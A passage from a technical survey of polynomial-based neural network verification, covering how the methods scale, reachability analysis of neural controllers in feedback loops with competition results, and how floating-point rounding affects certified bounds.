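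Depth is much less of a problem here than in BERN-NN, because a new layer only adds variables. Going from six to twelve hidden layers of 50 neurons would increase the order-2 matrix to 183,921 rows, about four times as many, while BERN-NN's tensor would grow by a factor of a billion.

Chen and colleagues timed order 1 on random networks with one hidden layer and as many neurons as inputs. On a laptop processor, it took 2.2 seconds with 25 inputs and 25 neurons, and 82 seconds with 50 of each. Doubling the network's size multiplied the time by 36, which corresponds to growth with roughly the fifth power of the size.

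### Reducing generators and degrees

Capping the number of generators in a polynomial zonotope keeps the count small at any depth. A box around the values of 50 neurons, for example, needs only 50 generators. But the box does not preserve the directions of the errors it replaces, which brings back the wrapping effect. Replacing dependent generators with a box also removes their link to the input.

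Switching from quadratic to linear approximations after the first two layers of ACAS Xu, as Kochdumper and colleagues did, also limits the growth. A linear approximation creates no products, so each later layer adds at most 50 independent generators, and the set ends up with 125 dependent and at most 2,575 independent ones. A third quadratic layer would have produced millions of generators, which may be why they stopped at two. However, each undecided ReLU from the third layer on has the full error of the parallelogram.

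Lowering the degree can lose a proof. When Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues reduced the weight polynomials of their analog networks from degree 3 to degree 1 and used ordinary zonotopes, the enclosure for one input of the Iris network crossed the decision boundary. They verified the same input with polynomial zonotopes. This is a single example, and the curvature was in the weights rather than the activation functions.

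BERN-NN can linearize its polynomials every few layers, but this discards their curvature. On ACAS Xu, linearizing after every second layer would keep the degree at 4 or below, so each polynomial would have at most 3,125 coefficients instead of 1.16 billion. Linearizing after every third layer would raise that maximum to 59,049. Linearization doesn't help with images, because in this format even a linear function of 784 inputs needs $2^{784}$ coefficients.

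### Storing terms separately

The implicit Bernstein form removes that obstacle by storing each term separately. After one hidden layer, each term for MNIST takes $784 \times 3$ numbers, and a whole polynomial would take up to 726 million. That is still a lot for one neuron, but it would fit in a graphics card's memory.

To get a bound, the tool still has to compute all $3^{784}$ entries of the full tensor, unless it treats each term separately, which gives looser bounds.

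With few inputs and many layers, the implicit form can be larger than the tensor. For ACAS Xu after six layers, the implicit form has 11.2 million terms with $5 \times 65$ numbers each, or 3.7 billion numbers in total, about three times the size of the tensor. This count assumes that all possible terms occur, so the implicit form may be smaller in practice.

### Sparsity and its limits

If an SOS method splits the matrix into blocks that each cover two neighbouring layers, the largest block for ACAS Xu has 100 variables, and its order-2 matrix has 5,151 rows instead of 46,971. The bound at a given order may be looser, since a multiplier cannot combine variables from distant layers. A block of this size still has about 4.6 million unknowns, so order 2 is still too large for a standard solver.

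Sparsity helps much more in some other fields. Magron and Wang report that exploiting it makes it possible to solve electricity grid problems with tens of thousands of variables and constraints. Each node in a grid is connected to only a few others, whereas a neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron in the previous layer.

When the blocks overlap heavily, splitting the matrix can even slow the solver down. Chen and colleagues compared the sparse version with a single matrix at order 1, on a Max-Cut problem with 100 nodes and half of all pairs connected. The sparse version had 13 blocks with up to 88 variables each and took 139 seconds, while the single matrix gave the same bound in 10 seconds. Their blocks for a network with one hidden layer overlap in a similar way, because every block contains all the inputs.

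Chen and colleagues' sublevel hierarchy, which adds order-2 terms for small groups of variables, is practical at these sizes but achieves less as the network grows. On the network with five inputs and five neurons and a wide perturbation set, it removed 87.5% of the gap between the order-1 bound and the best value found. With 50 inputs and 50 neurons, groups of eight variables raised the time from 82 to 333 seconds and lowered the bound from 73.6 to 69.9, while the best value found was 27.3. They call large real networks "a big challenge" for the approach.

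### Making the network smaller

Network reduction shrinks the problem by merging neurons that behave almost alike. It covers the difference between them with an interval, so the smaller network's outputs enclose the original's. Halving the number of neurons in ACAS Xu would reduce the order-2 matrix from 46,971 rows to 12,246, and the number of independent generators after two quadratic layers from 2,375 to 875. But the added interval loosens the bounds, so a property that holds by a small margin may no longer be certified. BERN-NN would have fewer Bernstein tensors to compute, but each would stay the same size, because that depends on the number of inputs and the depth.

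Designers can also build a smaller network from the start. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues shrank the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 pixels to simplify the circuit and save energy. This cuts the number of terms in a general quadratic from 308,505 to 19,503. As with Latorre and colleagues' pruning, the result applies only to the smaller network.

### The largest networks handled

The table lists some of the largest networks in published tests of each approach. The figures for linear bounds come from the regular track of the 2025 verification competition and exclude VGG16, a larger network in the extended track.

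| Approach | Network | Varying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds and splitting | Image generators, up to 68 million parameters | 5 |
| Linear bounds and splitting | Image classifiers, up to 3.8 million parameters | up to 9,408 |
| Bernstein polynomials (BERN-NN) | More than 1,000 neurons | not stated |
| Taylor models (POLAR) | Three hidden layers of 64 neurons | 12 |
| Polynomial zonotopes | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | 3 |
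| Polynomial zonotopes | Three hidden layers of 100 neurons | 12 |
| SOS, order 1 with some order-2 terms | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | 50 |
| Krivine certificates (LiPopt) | Hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, 95% of weights removed | 784 |

The largest image classifiers in the competition have nearly 300 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000. They also have up to 1,900 times as many inputs, which is a bigger problem for most polynomial methods.

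Two tools avoid these limits by making less use of polynomials. SDP-CROWN passes on only linear bounds and has handled networks with up to 65,000 neurons. BernBRS never multiplies out the layers and has handled networks with up to 2.3 million parameters.

The newest test of polynomial zonotopes, by Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues in 2026, includes a convolutional network with 196 inputs, one 7 × 7 filter and a layer of 64 neurons. The image was fixed, and only three properties of the circuit varied. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues say that the small size of their networks isn't a limitation of the verification method, and cite the 2025 competition as evidence that verification scales much further. But the team behind CORA, the toolbox they used, entered that competition with ordinary zonotopes. The growth formulas give Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues' claim some support when so few quantities vary, since a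 polynomial in three variables has only 47,905 terms even at a total degree of 64. The independent generators would still need reducing every few layers.

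## Does it matter that the network sits in a feedback loop?

Most polynomial methods become impractical with hundreds of inputs, but a controller usually reads only a few numbers, such as positions, angles and speeds. Kochdumper and colleagues call the analysis of such controllers the main application of polynomial zonotopes. However, overestimates carry over from one control cycle to the next, often over dozens of cycles.

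### One control cycle

The physical system, called the plant, follows a differential equation

$$\dot x = f(x, u, w),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control input and $w$ a disturbance within known bounds. A sampled-data controller reads the state at times $0, \Delta t, 2\Delta t, \dots$, computes $u$ from it, and holds $u$ constant until the next reading. The reachable set has to cover every starting state in a given initial set and every allowed disturbance. No algorithm can compute it exactly for nonlinear systems in general, so verifiers compute an enclosure. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe region, the system is safe. If it ends up inside the goal region, every trajectory reaches the goal.

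For each control period, a verifier does the following:

1. Enclose the network's outputs over the current set of states.
2. Combine the states with the control inputs that the network computes from them.
3. Follow the differential equation for one period, treating $u$ as an extra state variable whose derivative is zero. This gives one enclosure for the end of the period and another for all the times in between.
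4. Drop $u$ and return to step 1.

Holding the control input constant between updates can change the verification result. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly competition for verifying systems with neural networks in a feedback loop. Three tools proved that a controller updated every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required range of angles within half a second. A fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, and a pendulum simulated that way doesn't reach the range in time.

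### Keeping the state and the input linked

Take the plant $\dot x = u$ with a control period of 1, and a small ReLU network that computes

$$u = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -\tfrac12 x.$$

Each cycle halves the state. Starting from $[-1,1]$, the true reachable set after ten cycles is about $[-0.001, 0.001]$.

Suppose a verifier computes the exact range of the network's output, $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and passes it to the plant as an interval. The new state $x + u$ then ranges over $[-1.5, 1.5]$, because the interval allows $u = 0.5$ when $x = 1$. The set grows by half in every cycle and reaches $[-57.7, 57.7]$ after ten, so even exact output bounds can fail in a feedback loop.

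Linear bounds that keep $x$ as a variable avoid this, which is enough to make the proof work in this example. With the parallelogram relaxation for both neurons, $u = -0.5x \pm 0.25$, so the new state is $0.5x \pm 0.25$, which lies in $[-0.75, 0.75]$. Raising the degree tightens the enclosure. With the best uniform quadratics, the error falls to $\pm 0.0625$ and the new state lies in $[-0.5625, 0.5625]$. The linear enclosure is a third wider than the quadratic one after one cycle, but the difference compounds, and after ten cycles the linear enclosure is 18 times as wide (0.056 against 0.003).

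Polynomial zonotopes keep the link through shared dependent factors. The symbolic zonotopes of Trapiello and colleagues, which are linear, keep it through numbered symbols. POLAR writes every polynomial as a function of the initial state and time, so a state in the fiftieth cycle is still expressed in terms of where the system started.

### Why enclosures explode

Plants and networks are usually nonlinear, so the overestimate in one cycle depends on the width of the set. As a simple model, suppose that the true system halves the width $w$ in each cycle and that a linear enclosure adds an error of $w^2$:

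$$w_{k+1} = \tfrac12 w_k + w_k^2 .$$

If the initial width is below 0.5, the enclosure shrinks towards zero. From 0.6, it grows slowly to 0.66 and 0.77 in the first two cycles, but exceeds 80 after seven. Cutting the initial set in half gives two sets of width 0.3, which both shrink. But splitting takes a lot of computation when many state variables start out uncertain, since halving the ranges of $d$ variables gives $2^d$ boxes. A higher degree can also help. If the error were $w^3$ instead of $w^2$, the enclosure would shrink from any width below 0.7.

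Curvature in the plant is a separate reason to use polynomials. Suppose a vehicle travels a distance of 1 in a direction $\theta$ that could be anywhere between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ radians. Its possible positions $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ form an arc with no area, but any convex set containing the arc has an area of at least 0.079. The polynomials $1 - \theta^2/2$ and $\theta - \theta^3/6$ follow the arc with errors below 0.003. With a convex enclosure, the verifier would also have to compute the network's response to positions the vehicle can't reach.

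### Two sets of timings

Kochdumper and colleagues compared polynomial zonotopes with other tools on ten benchmarks, using ReLU, sigmoid and tanh controllers. They copied the other tools' times from the papers by those tools' developers, who had chosen their own settings and used different hardware. In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express and six competing methods on one machine, but chose the competitors' settings themselves. The table shows the time in seconds for some tanh controllers. The first three columns of times come from Kochdumper and colleagues, except for POLAR's time on TORA, which is from POLAR's own paper. The last two come from Wang and colleagues, who ran polynomial zonotopes using the tool CORA. A dash means that the tool failed.

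| Benchmark | State variables | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes | POLAR-Express | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 48 | 25 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| B2 | 2 | – | 3 | – | 1.8 | – |
| B5 | 3 | 168 | 31 | 2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| TORA (a cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 70 | 32 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 1,512 | 312 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

In the 2022 comparison, polynomial zonotopes look much better than the other methods. On cruise control they were 156 times faster than POLAR. They also did well with ReLU controllers. On a car model whose controller has 500 neurons, they took 3 seconds, while JuliaReach, which uses zonotopes for the network, took 93, and Sherlock, which fits a polynomial to samples of the whole network, took 526. The clearest exception is B2 with the tanh controller, where POLAR succeeded and polynomial zonotopes failed.

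Most of this lead disappears when both tools run on the same machine, but hardware can't explain the change. Wang and colleagues state that single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR for controllers without ReLU, and it took 4.5 seconds on cruise control. Huang and colleagues had reported 312 seconds for POLAR on a computer with the same description. If the tasks were the same, most of the difference must come from the settings or the implementation. Verisig 2.0's time on this benchmark also varies between papers, from 1,512 to 5,045 seconds.

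In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express settled all 29 tasks. CORA settled 25, but Wang and colleagues found signs that it was unsound on two benchmarks. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, simulated trajectories left the region that CORA had computed to contain them. Only POLAR-Express verified the quadrotor, in 529 seconds.

### The effect of the degree

POLAR's tests on the quadrotor come closest to isolating the effect of the degree. The table extends the earlier results for the full tool to degrees 2, 3 and 4 at each radius of the initial set, with running times in brackets. The widths are again those of one variable's remainder after 50 cycles, in thousandths.

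| Radius | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 (231 s) | 0.065 (251 s) | 0.062 (270 s) |
| 0.1 | 1.1 (289 s) | 0.22 (287 s) | 0.19 (304 s) |
| 0.2 | – | 1.6 (394 s) | 0.81 (396 s) |
| 0.4 | – | – | 37 (1,271 s) |

A higher degree only tightens an already good result when the initial set is small, but it determines whether the analysis finishes when the set is large, as in the simple model. It adds little running time here.

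Splitting would have required a lot of computation with this tool. In the competition's version of the benchmark, six of the 12 state variables start in an interval of radius 0.4. Halving all six gives 64 boxes of radius 0.2. At nearly 400 seconds each, they would take about seven hours on one core, compared with 21 minutes for degree 4 without splitting. A verifier might not need to split all six, though, and could run the boxes in parallel.

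The test doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the network or the plant, because the degree applies to both and a quadrotor's equations contain many products, sines and cosines. The test also omits degree 1, so it doesn't include a fully linear analysis.

### Linear methods in the loop

Wang and colleagues included a linear baseline that uses α,β-CROWN to bound the network's outputs and passes them as an interval to Flow\*, a tool that analyses differential equations with Taylor models. It settled only two of the 29 tasks. Passing an interval repeats the mistake from the first example by dropping the link between the network's inputs and outputs, so the result is weak evidence about linear bounds that keep that link.

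CROWN-Reach, a newer tool from the α,β-CROWN group, preserves the dependence of the network's output on the state. It bounds the network by linear functions of the state plus an error, and substitutes the plant's Taylor models into them. On TORA with a sigmoid controller, the interval baseline failed after 218 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the property in 7.1 seconds in the 2026 competition, apparently without splitting. Both tests used the same initial set and goal, but ran on different machines.

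Star sets, another linear option, describe each point as a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors, whose coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. If the plant is also linear, the state and the input can share these coefficients, which preserves the link between them. For ReLU networks, splitting at every undecided neuron makes the result exact. But the number of sets then grows in each cycle, so the early tools had to merge them into convex hulls or boxes. Kochdumper and colleagues note that this often causes large overestimates.

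The published results for star sets on nonlinear plants are poor. NNV, the main tool of this kind, settled none of the 29 tasks. Huang and colleagues report that, even with extensive splitting, it completed only 25 of 30 cycles on a benchmark for controlling a rigid body's orientation before it ran out of memory. Competitors ran both tests, and Huang and colleagues suspect that NNV failed because it is designed for linear systems.

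### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. Each team tuned its own tool. Only CORA uses higher-degree polynomials for the network. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use linear enclosures for the network and Taylor models for the plant, so the competition partly tests whether a nonlinear enclosure of the network helps when the plant's enclosure is already nonlinear.

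The table gives the times in seconds for the properties that at least one of these three tools proved. The number of boxes is in brackets where a team split the initial set into a fixed grid. A dash means the tool did not prove the property.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 65.6 (240) |
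| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| TORA, tanh output | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | – | 67.3 (225) | 824.7 (72) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 (1,024) | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 (640) | – |
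| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 (25) | 7.6 |

The table omits an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, for which two of the teams wrote special algorithms; a cartpole benchmark, which CORA proved only for a smaller initial set; and two properties that all three tools disproved by following a single trajectory.

CROWN-Reach proved all 11 properties, CORA 10 and JuliaReach 9. So linear bounds on the network are enough for most of these systems, if the tool keeps the link and splits where necessary. For systems with four or fewer state variables, splitting can even work better than polynomials. CORA failed on the double pendulum, which both linear tools proved. On the standard navigation controller, it needed recursive splitting and took three times as long as CROWN-Reach.

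The quadrotor shows the opposite. CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to split the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each uncertain variable. This fits the expectation that a higher polynomial degree is worthwhile when many variables start in wide intervals. CORA had trouble with the quadrotor earlier, so its result calls for some caution, but CROWN-Reach and POLAR-Express reached the same verdict. The published description of the server lists no GPU, and running without one may also have slowed CROWN-Reach.

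Smaller differences in time mean little. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes after its team rewrote the Taylor-model code. immrax used no polynomials and proved cruise control in 0.12 seconds and two of the TORA properties in 0.04 seconds each, but it solved an easier problem, in which the controller updates continuously. For attitude control, immrax's results table is inconsistent with the text on whether it proved or disproved the property.

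Two benchmarks have not been fully solved. One is a cartpole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 cycles. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its size in each of the four variables, or 2.6% of its original volume.

The other is the docking of a spacecraft, whose speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear condition. The size of the initial set probably matters at least as much. In tests by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified a docking benchmark with the same kind of condition, but the spacecraft's starting position was uncertain by only 2 units in each direction and its starting velocity was fixed. In the competition, the starting position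 is uncertain by 36 units and the starting velocity varies too. The plant is linear, so the network must cause much of the growth that CORA's team observed in its enclosures.

All of these systems are small, with between two and 12 state variables. Sasaki and colleagues note that the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The controllers take at most 12 numbers as input, so none of these results applies to a controller that steers by camera images.

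### Controllers that optimise as they run

In April 2026, Le and colleagues applied Taylor models to loops without a neural network. In each control period, their controller chooses its next few inputs by running a fixed number of gradient-descent steps to minimise an objective function. They treat gradient descent as a digital system nested inside the physical one, with the planned inputs as additional state variables. For a two-dimensional quadcopter, five seconds of flight involve 50 control cycles of five gradient steps each, so errors can build up over 250 steps, compared with 400 for a cartpole.

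The formulas are also much more complicated than a network's layers. The derivative of the quadcopter's cost with respect to one input has 75 terms, some of which multiply sines, hyperbolic tangents and predicted positions. The corresponding derivative for the cartpole is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. To control the remainders, Le and colleagues apply shrink wrapping separately to the physical and the digital variables, and carry the digital remainders symbolically, much as POLAR does between layers. The formulas have no ReLUs to split, and polynomials should have their greatest advantage over linear functions on products like those in the quadcopter's derivative. Le and colleagues know of no earlier reachability method for gradient-descent controllers of nonlinear systems, so there is no linear result to compare with theirs.

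## When a computed bound is a proof

A bug may explain why CORA appeared unsound in the tests by Wang and colleagues. But even a program without bugs can return a false bound if it ignores rounding, treats a solver's approximate answer as exact, or analyses a different network from the one in use.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers store each number to only 24 significant binary digits in single precision, or 53 in double precision. Each operation rounds its result, with a relative error of up to $2^{-24}$ (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$) or $2^{-53}$ (about $10^{-16}$). Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier that neglects these errors can certify a network that isn't robust.

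The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the program rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the exact result stays inside. PyRAT does this for every operation, but only on a CPU, and users can switch it off to save time (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024)). GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, turns each coefficient of its linear bounds into an interval. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

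Outward rounding can also reduce the number of certificates, because the intervals widen from layer to layer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ran GPUPoly on five image classifiers. In single precision it certified almost nothing on four of them, but in double precision it lost no certificates to rounding.

Taylor models can account for rounding errors in the remainder. If rounding changes a coefficient by at most $\delta$ and all variables lie in $[-1,1]$, widening the remainder by $\delta$ on each side covers the change.

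The size of these errors depends on the basis in which the program writes its polynomials. On $[0,1]$, the polynomial $(1-x)^{20}$ lies between 0 and 1, but its coefficients in ordinary powers of $x$ alternate in sign and reach 184,756 in absolute value. At $x = 1$ the terms sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to $2^{20}$, so a relative error of $2^{-24}$ in each coefficient can shift the result by $2^{20} \cdot 2^{-24} = 1/16$. In the Bernstein basis the coefficients are $1, 0, \dots, 0$, and the same relative error shifts the result by at most $2^{-24}$.

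The error in a polynomial's value is a weighted average of the errors in its Bernstein coefficients, so evaluation doesn't magnify them. Subdivision doesn't either, because it only averages coefficients.

The Bernstein basis can have the same problem. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 20 stays between −1 and 1 on $[-1,1]$, but one of its Bernstein coefficients there is about 746,000. Best uniform approximations of high degree oscillate similarly around the function they approximate. Kern and colleagues use polynomials of degree up to 247, and write them as sums of Chebyshev polynomials instead.

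### Repairing a sum-of-squares certificate

Semidefinite solvers also run in floating point and stop when their answer is nearly right. An SOS certificate needs an exact identity and a matrix $Q$ without negative eigenvalues, but the solver's $Q$ may have a slightly negative eigenvalue, and the two sides of the identity may differ by a small polynomial $r$.

The earlier certificate for $y \le (x+1)/2$, with $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x \in [-1,1]$, works only if the multipliers are exactly $\lambda = \tfrac14$ and $\tau = -1$. If the solver returns $\lambda = 0.2501$, the equations give $Q_{11} = 0.2499$ and $Q_{22} = 0.2501$. The smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ is then slightly negative, about −0.00008, so the proof fails.

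One repair is to subtract the defect from the bound. If no eigenvalue of $Q$ lies below $-\delta$, then $w^{\mathsf T} Q w \ge -\delta\,\|w\|^2$. With all variables scaled to $[-1,1]$, each of the $N$ monomials in $w$ has size at most 1, so $\|w\|^2 \le N$. For the same reason, $r$ is never larger in size than the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients $r_\alpha$. If the multipliers of the inequalities are valid, this gives

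$$m(z) \;\ge\; L - \delta N - \sum_\alpha |r_\alpha| .$$

In the example, $N = 3$ and $r = 0$, so the failed certificate still proves $y \le (x+1)/2 + 0.00025$. If a multiplier's matrix has a slightly negative eigenvalue, the bound needs a similar allowance, multiplied by the largest value of that multiplier's constraint.

Another repair is to ask for a slightly weaker bound from the start, which leaves room for errors. For $y \le (x+1)/2 + 0.01$, the multipliers $\lambda = 0.255$ and $\tau = -1$ give the exact identity

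$$\frac{x+1}{2} + 0.01 - y = \tfrac14(1+x-2y)^2 + 0.005\,(1+x^2) + 0.255\,(1-x^2) - y(y-x).$$

All eigenvalues of $Q$ are now positive, and the smallest is about 0.0033. A program can therefore round the solver's multipliers to short decimals, recompute $Q$ from the equations in exact arithmetic, and check that $Q$ still has no negative eigenvalues.

The loss is usually small. At order 2, the problem for an ACAS Xu network has 46,971 monomials, so eigenvalues that are off by $10^{-8}$ lower the bound by about 0.0005, which matters only if the margin is tiny. But the program must also prove the eigenvalue bound, because a numerically computed eigenvalue is approximate.

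### Rounding in the deployed network

Even an exact bound on the real-number network may not hold for the deployed network, because the deployed network also rounds, and its result depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because $2^{24}+1$ needs 25 binary digits and single precision has only 24, while $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gives 1. A verifier that adds in the second order makes no rounding error, so even with outward rounding it computes the interval $[1,1]$, which doesn't contain the 0 that a network adding in the first order would output.

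*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that bounds computed with interval arithmetic contain the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the network. This guarantee does not hold if the order can vary, and in practice the order often varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

The paper tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly and β-CROWN, on networks built to behave differently in different numerical environments. One of these networks classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. All eight verifiers missed a change of this kind. None of them uses higher-degree polynomials, but methods that do also bound the network as computed in real arithmetic, so a higher degree does not protect against this failure.

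Ordinary networks are much less vulnerable to rounding errors. Murray examined a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions and uses a Lipschitz constant of the margin. On three normally trained networks, the search found false certificates only at radii of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and none for test images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors about a millionfold. This made at least 7.9% of the certificates for CIFAR-10 images false, while the network's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Rounding is therefore a serious concern if the weights come from an untrusted source or the margin is extremely small.

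Murray's remedy is to add two allowances for rounding to the earlier Lipschitz certificate, which requires a margin above $K\epsilon$. The perturbation set is now a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$, and $K$ is the margin's Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distances. Let $E_0$ bound the rounding error of the margin at the given input $x_0$, and $E$ the error anywhere in the ball. The network is robust if the margin it computes at $x_0$ exceeds

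$$K\epsilon + E_0 + E$$

for every rival class. Both allowances are necessary, because the network rounds at $x_0$ and again at the perturbed input. The error bounds hold for any order of addition, so they also cover hardware that changes the order, as long as the number format is known.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision. HIGGS contains particle physics data, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. For the last column, Murray tightened the error bounds by also running each network in double precision.

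| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With double-precision run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

CIFAR-10 is affected most because its inputs are large compared with the radius, and the rounding bounds grow with the size of the numbers. The theory also requires activation functions that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU. This rules out sigmoid and tanh. It also rules out polynomials of degree 2 or higher, because evaluating them involves multiplication, so the certificates don't cover Bernstein networks.

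SOS certificates can also bound rounding errors, and Magron and Wang devote a chapter to this application. Unless the result is extremely small, each floating-point operation returns the exact result times $1+\delta$, with $|\delta|$ at most $2^{-24}$ in single precision or $2^{-53}$ in double precision. A rounded polynomial calculation is therefore a polynomial in the inputs and the $\delta$s. But every operation adds a variable, and a single layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons has 10,000 multiplications.

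### Proofs about a substitute

Suppose a verifier has proved a margin for a polynomial network $p$, but the network in use is $f$. Let $\eta$ be a number such that every output of $p$ differs from the corresponding output of $f$ by at most $\eta$, for every $x$ in the perturbation set. Then

$$f_y(x) - f_j(x) \;\ge\; \bigl(p_y(x) - \eta\bigr) - \bigl(p_j(x) + \eta\bigr) = \bigl(p_y(x) - p_j(x)\bigr) - 2\eta .$$

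If the margin of $p$ stays above $2\eta$, the margin of $f$ stays positive and $f$ is robust. An input at which $p$ has a margin below $-2\eta$ is a counterexample for $f$. If the smallest margin of $p$ lies between these two values, it doesn't determine whether $f$ is robust.

The factor 2 allows for the worst case, in which $p$ overestimates the correct class's score and underestimates the rival's. The two errors often partly cancel, so bounding the difference between the two margins directly is better if the tool can do it.

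Comparing $p$ and $f$ at sample inputs doesn't yield a valid $\eta$ unless a derivative or Lipschitz bound covers the inputs between the samples. Albool and Shoukry have no such bound for their imitation of TinyBERT, so the imitation's margin, however large, doesn't prove anything about TinyBERT.

### Certifying the difference for encrypted networks

Kern and colleagues computed such an $\eta$ for their encrypted networks in May 2026. Here $f$ is the original network with ReLU or GELU activations, and $p$ is the polynomial version they deploy. The rule also works in this direction, so $p$ is robust if $f$ has a margin above $2\eta$. This helps because many leading verifiers can't readily handle high-degree polynomial networks.

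Subtracting the output ranges of the two networks would not give a useful $\eta$. Even for two identical networks with outputs in $[-15,15]$, it would give $[-30,30]$. Kern and colleagues instead follow the difference through the layers:

1. They bound each neuron's input in $p$ by running α-CROWN on $f$, while allowing every earlier activation to be off by its certified approximation error.
2. They fit a polynomial to the activation function on that range and certify its error $e$.
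3. They pass the difference $\Delta$ between the two networks through the layer. The linear part multiplies it by the weights. If an activation function's slope lies between 0 and 1, as for tanh, a difference of size at most $d$ becomes $\tfrac12\Delta \pm (\tfrac12 d + e)$.

By Kern and colleagues' theorem, no allowed input can leave the ranges proven in step 1. When they estimated the ranges from sample images instead, small rotations and added noise pushed 46.7% of the images in one CIFAR-10 test outside the ranges, where the polynomials diverge.

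The bounds on the difference hold for every allowed input, so the same $\eta$ applies to all images. The table shows what margin the $2\eta$ rule would require, a use of the bounds that Kern and colleagues don't discuss. The output span is the distance between the lowest and highest outputs on the dataset, so no image in the dataset can have a larger margin.

| Network | Activation | Degree | $\eta$ | Required margin | Output span |
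|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | ReLU | 119 | 2.93 | 5.86 | 51.7 |
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | GELU | 119 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 43.9 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | ReLU | 247 | 49.08 | 98.16 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | GELU | 247 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | GELU | 247 | 18.64 | 37.28 | 35.0 |

The GELU network loses almost nothing on MNIST, but the rule can't certify any image in the dataset for two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. An $\eta$ computed for a small box around one image would probably be much smaller.

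The encrypted calculation also differs from $p$, because encryption adds random noise. Kern and colleagues measured this noise only on samples, where it was at most about $10^{-4}$ for the CIFAR-10 networks. If a proven bound $\nu$ on the noise were available, the required margin would rise to $2(\eta + \nu)$.

### Checking the proof instead of the program

Elboher and colleagues point out that verifiers with sound algorithms sometimes have bugs in their code. One safeguard is to have a separate program check written proofs, such as those Marabou produces.

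Elboher and colleagues extend the idea to networks made smaller by merging neurons. One part of their proof shows that the smaller network has the property, and the other shows that its outputs enclose those of the original, so the $2\eta$ allowance is unnecessary. They had not yet evaluated the method.

Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to check the theory behind the floating-point certificates, but the Python program that issues them is unverified and could still contain errors.
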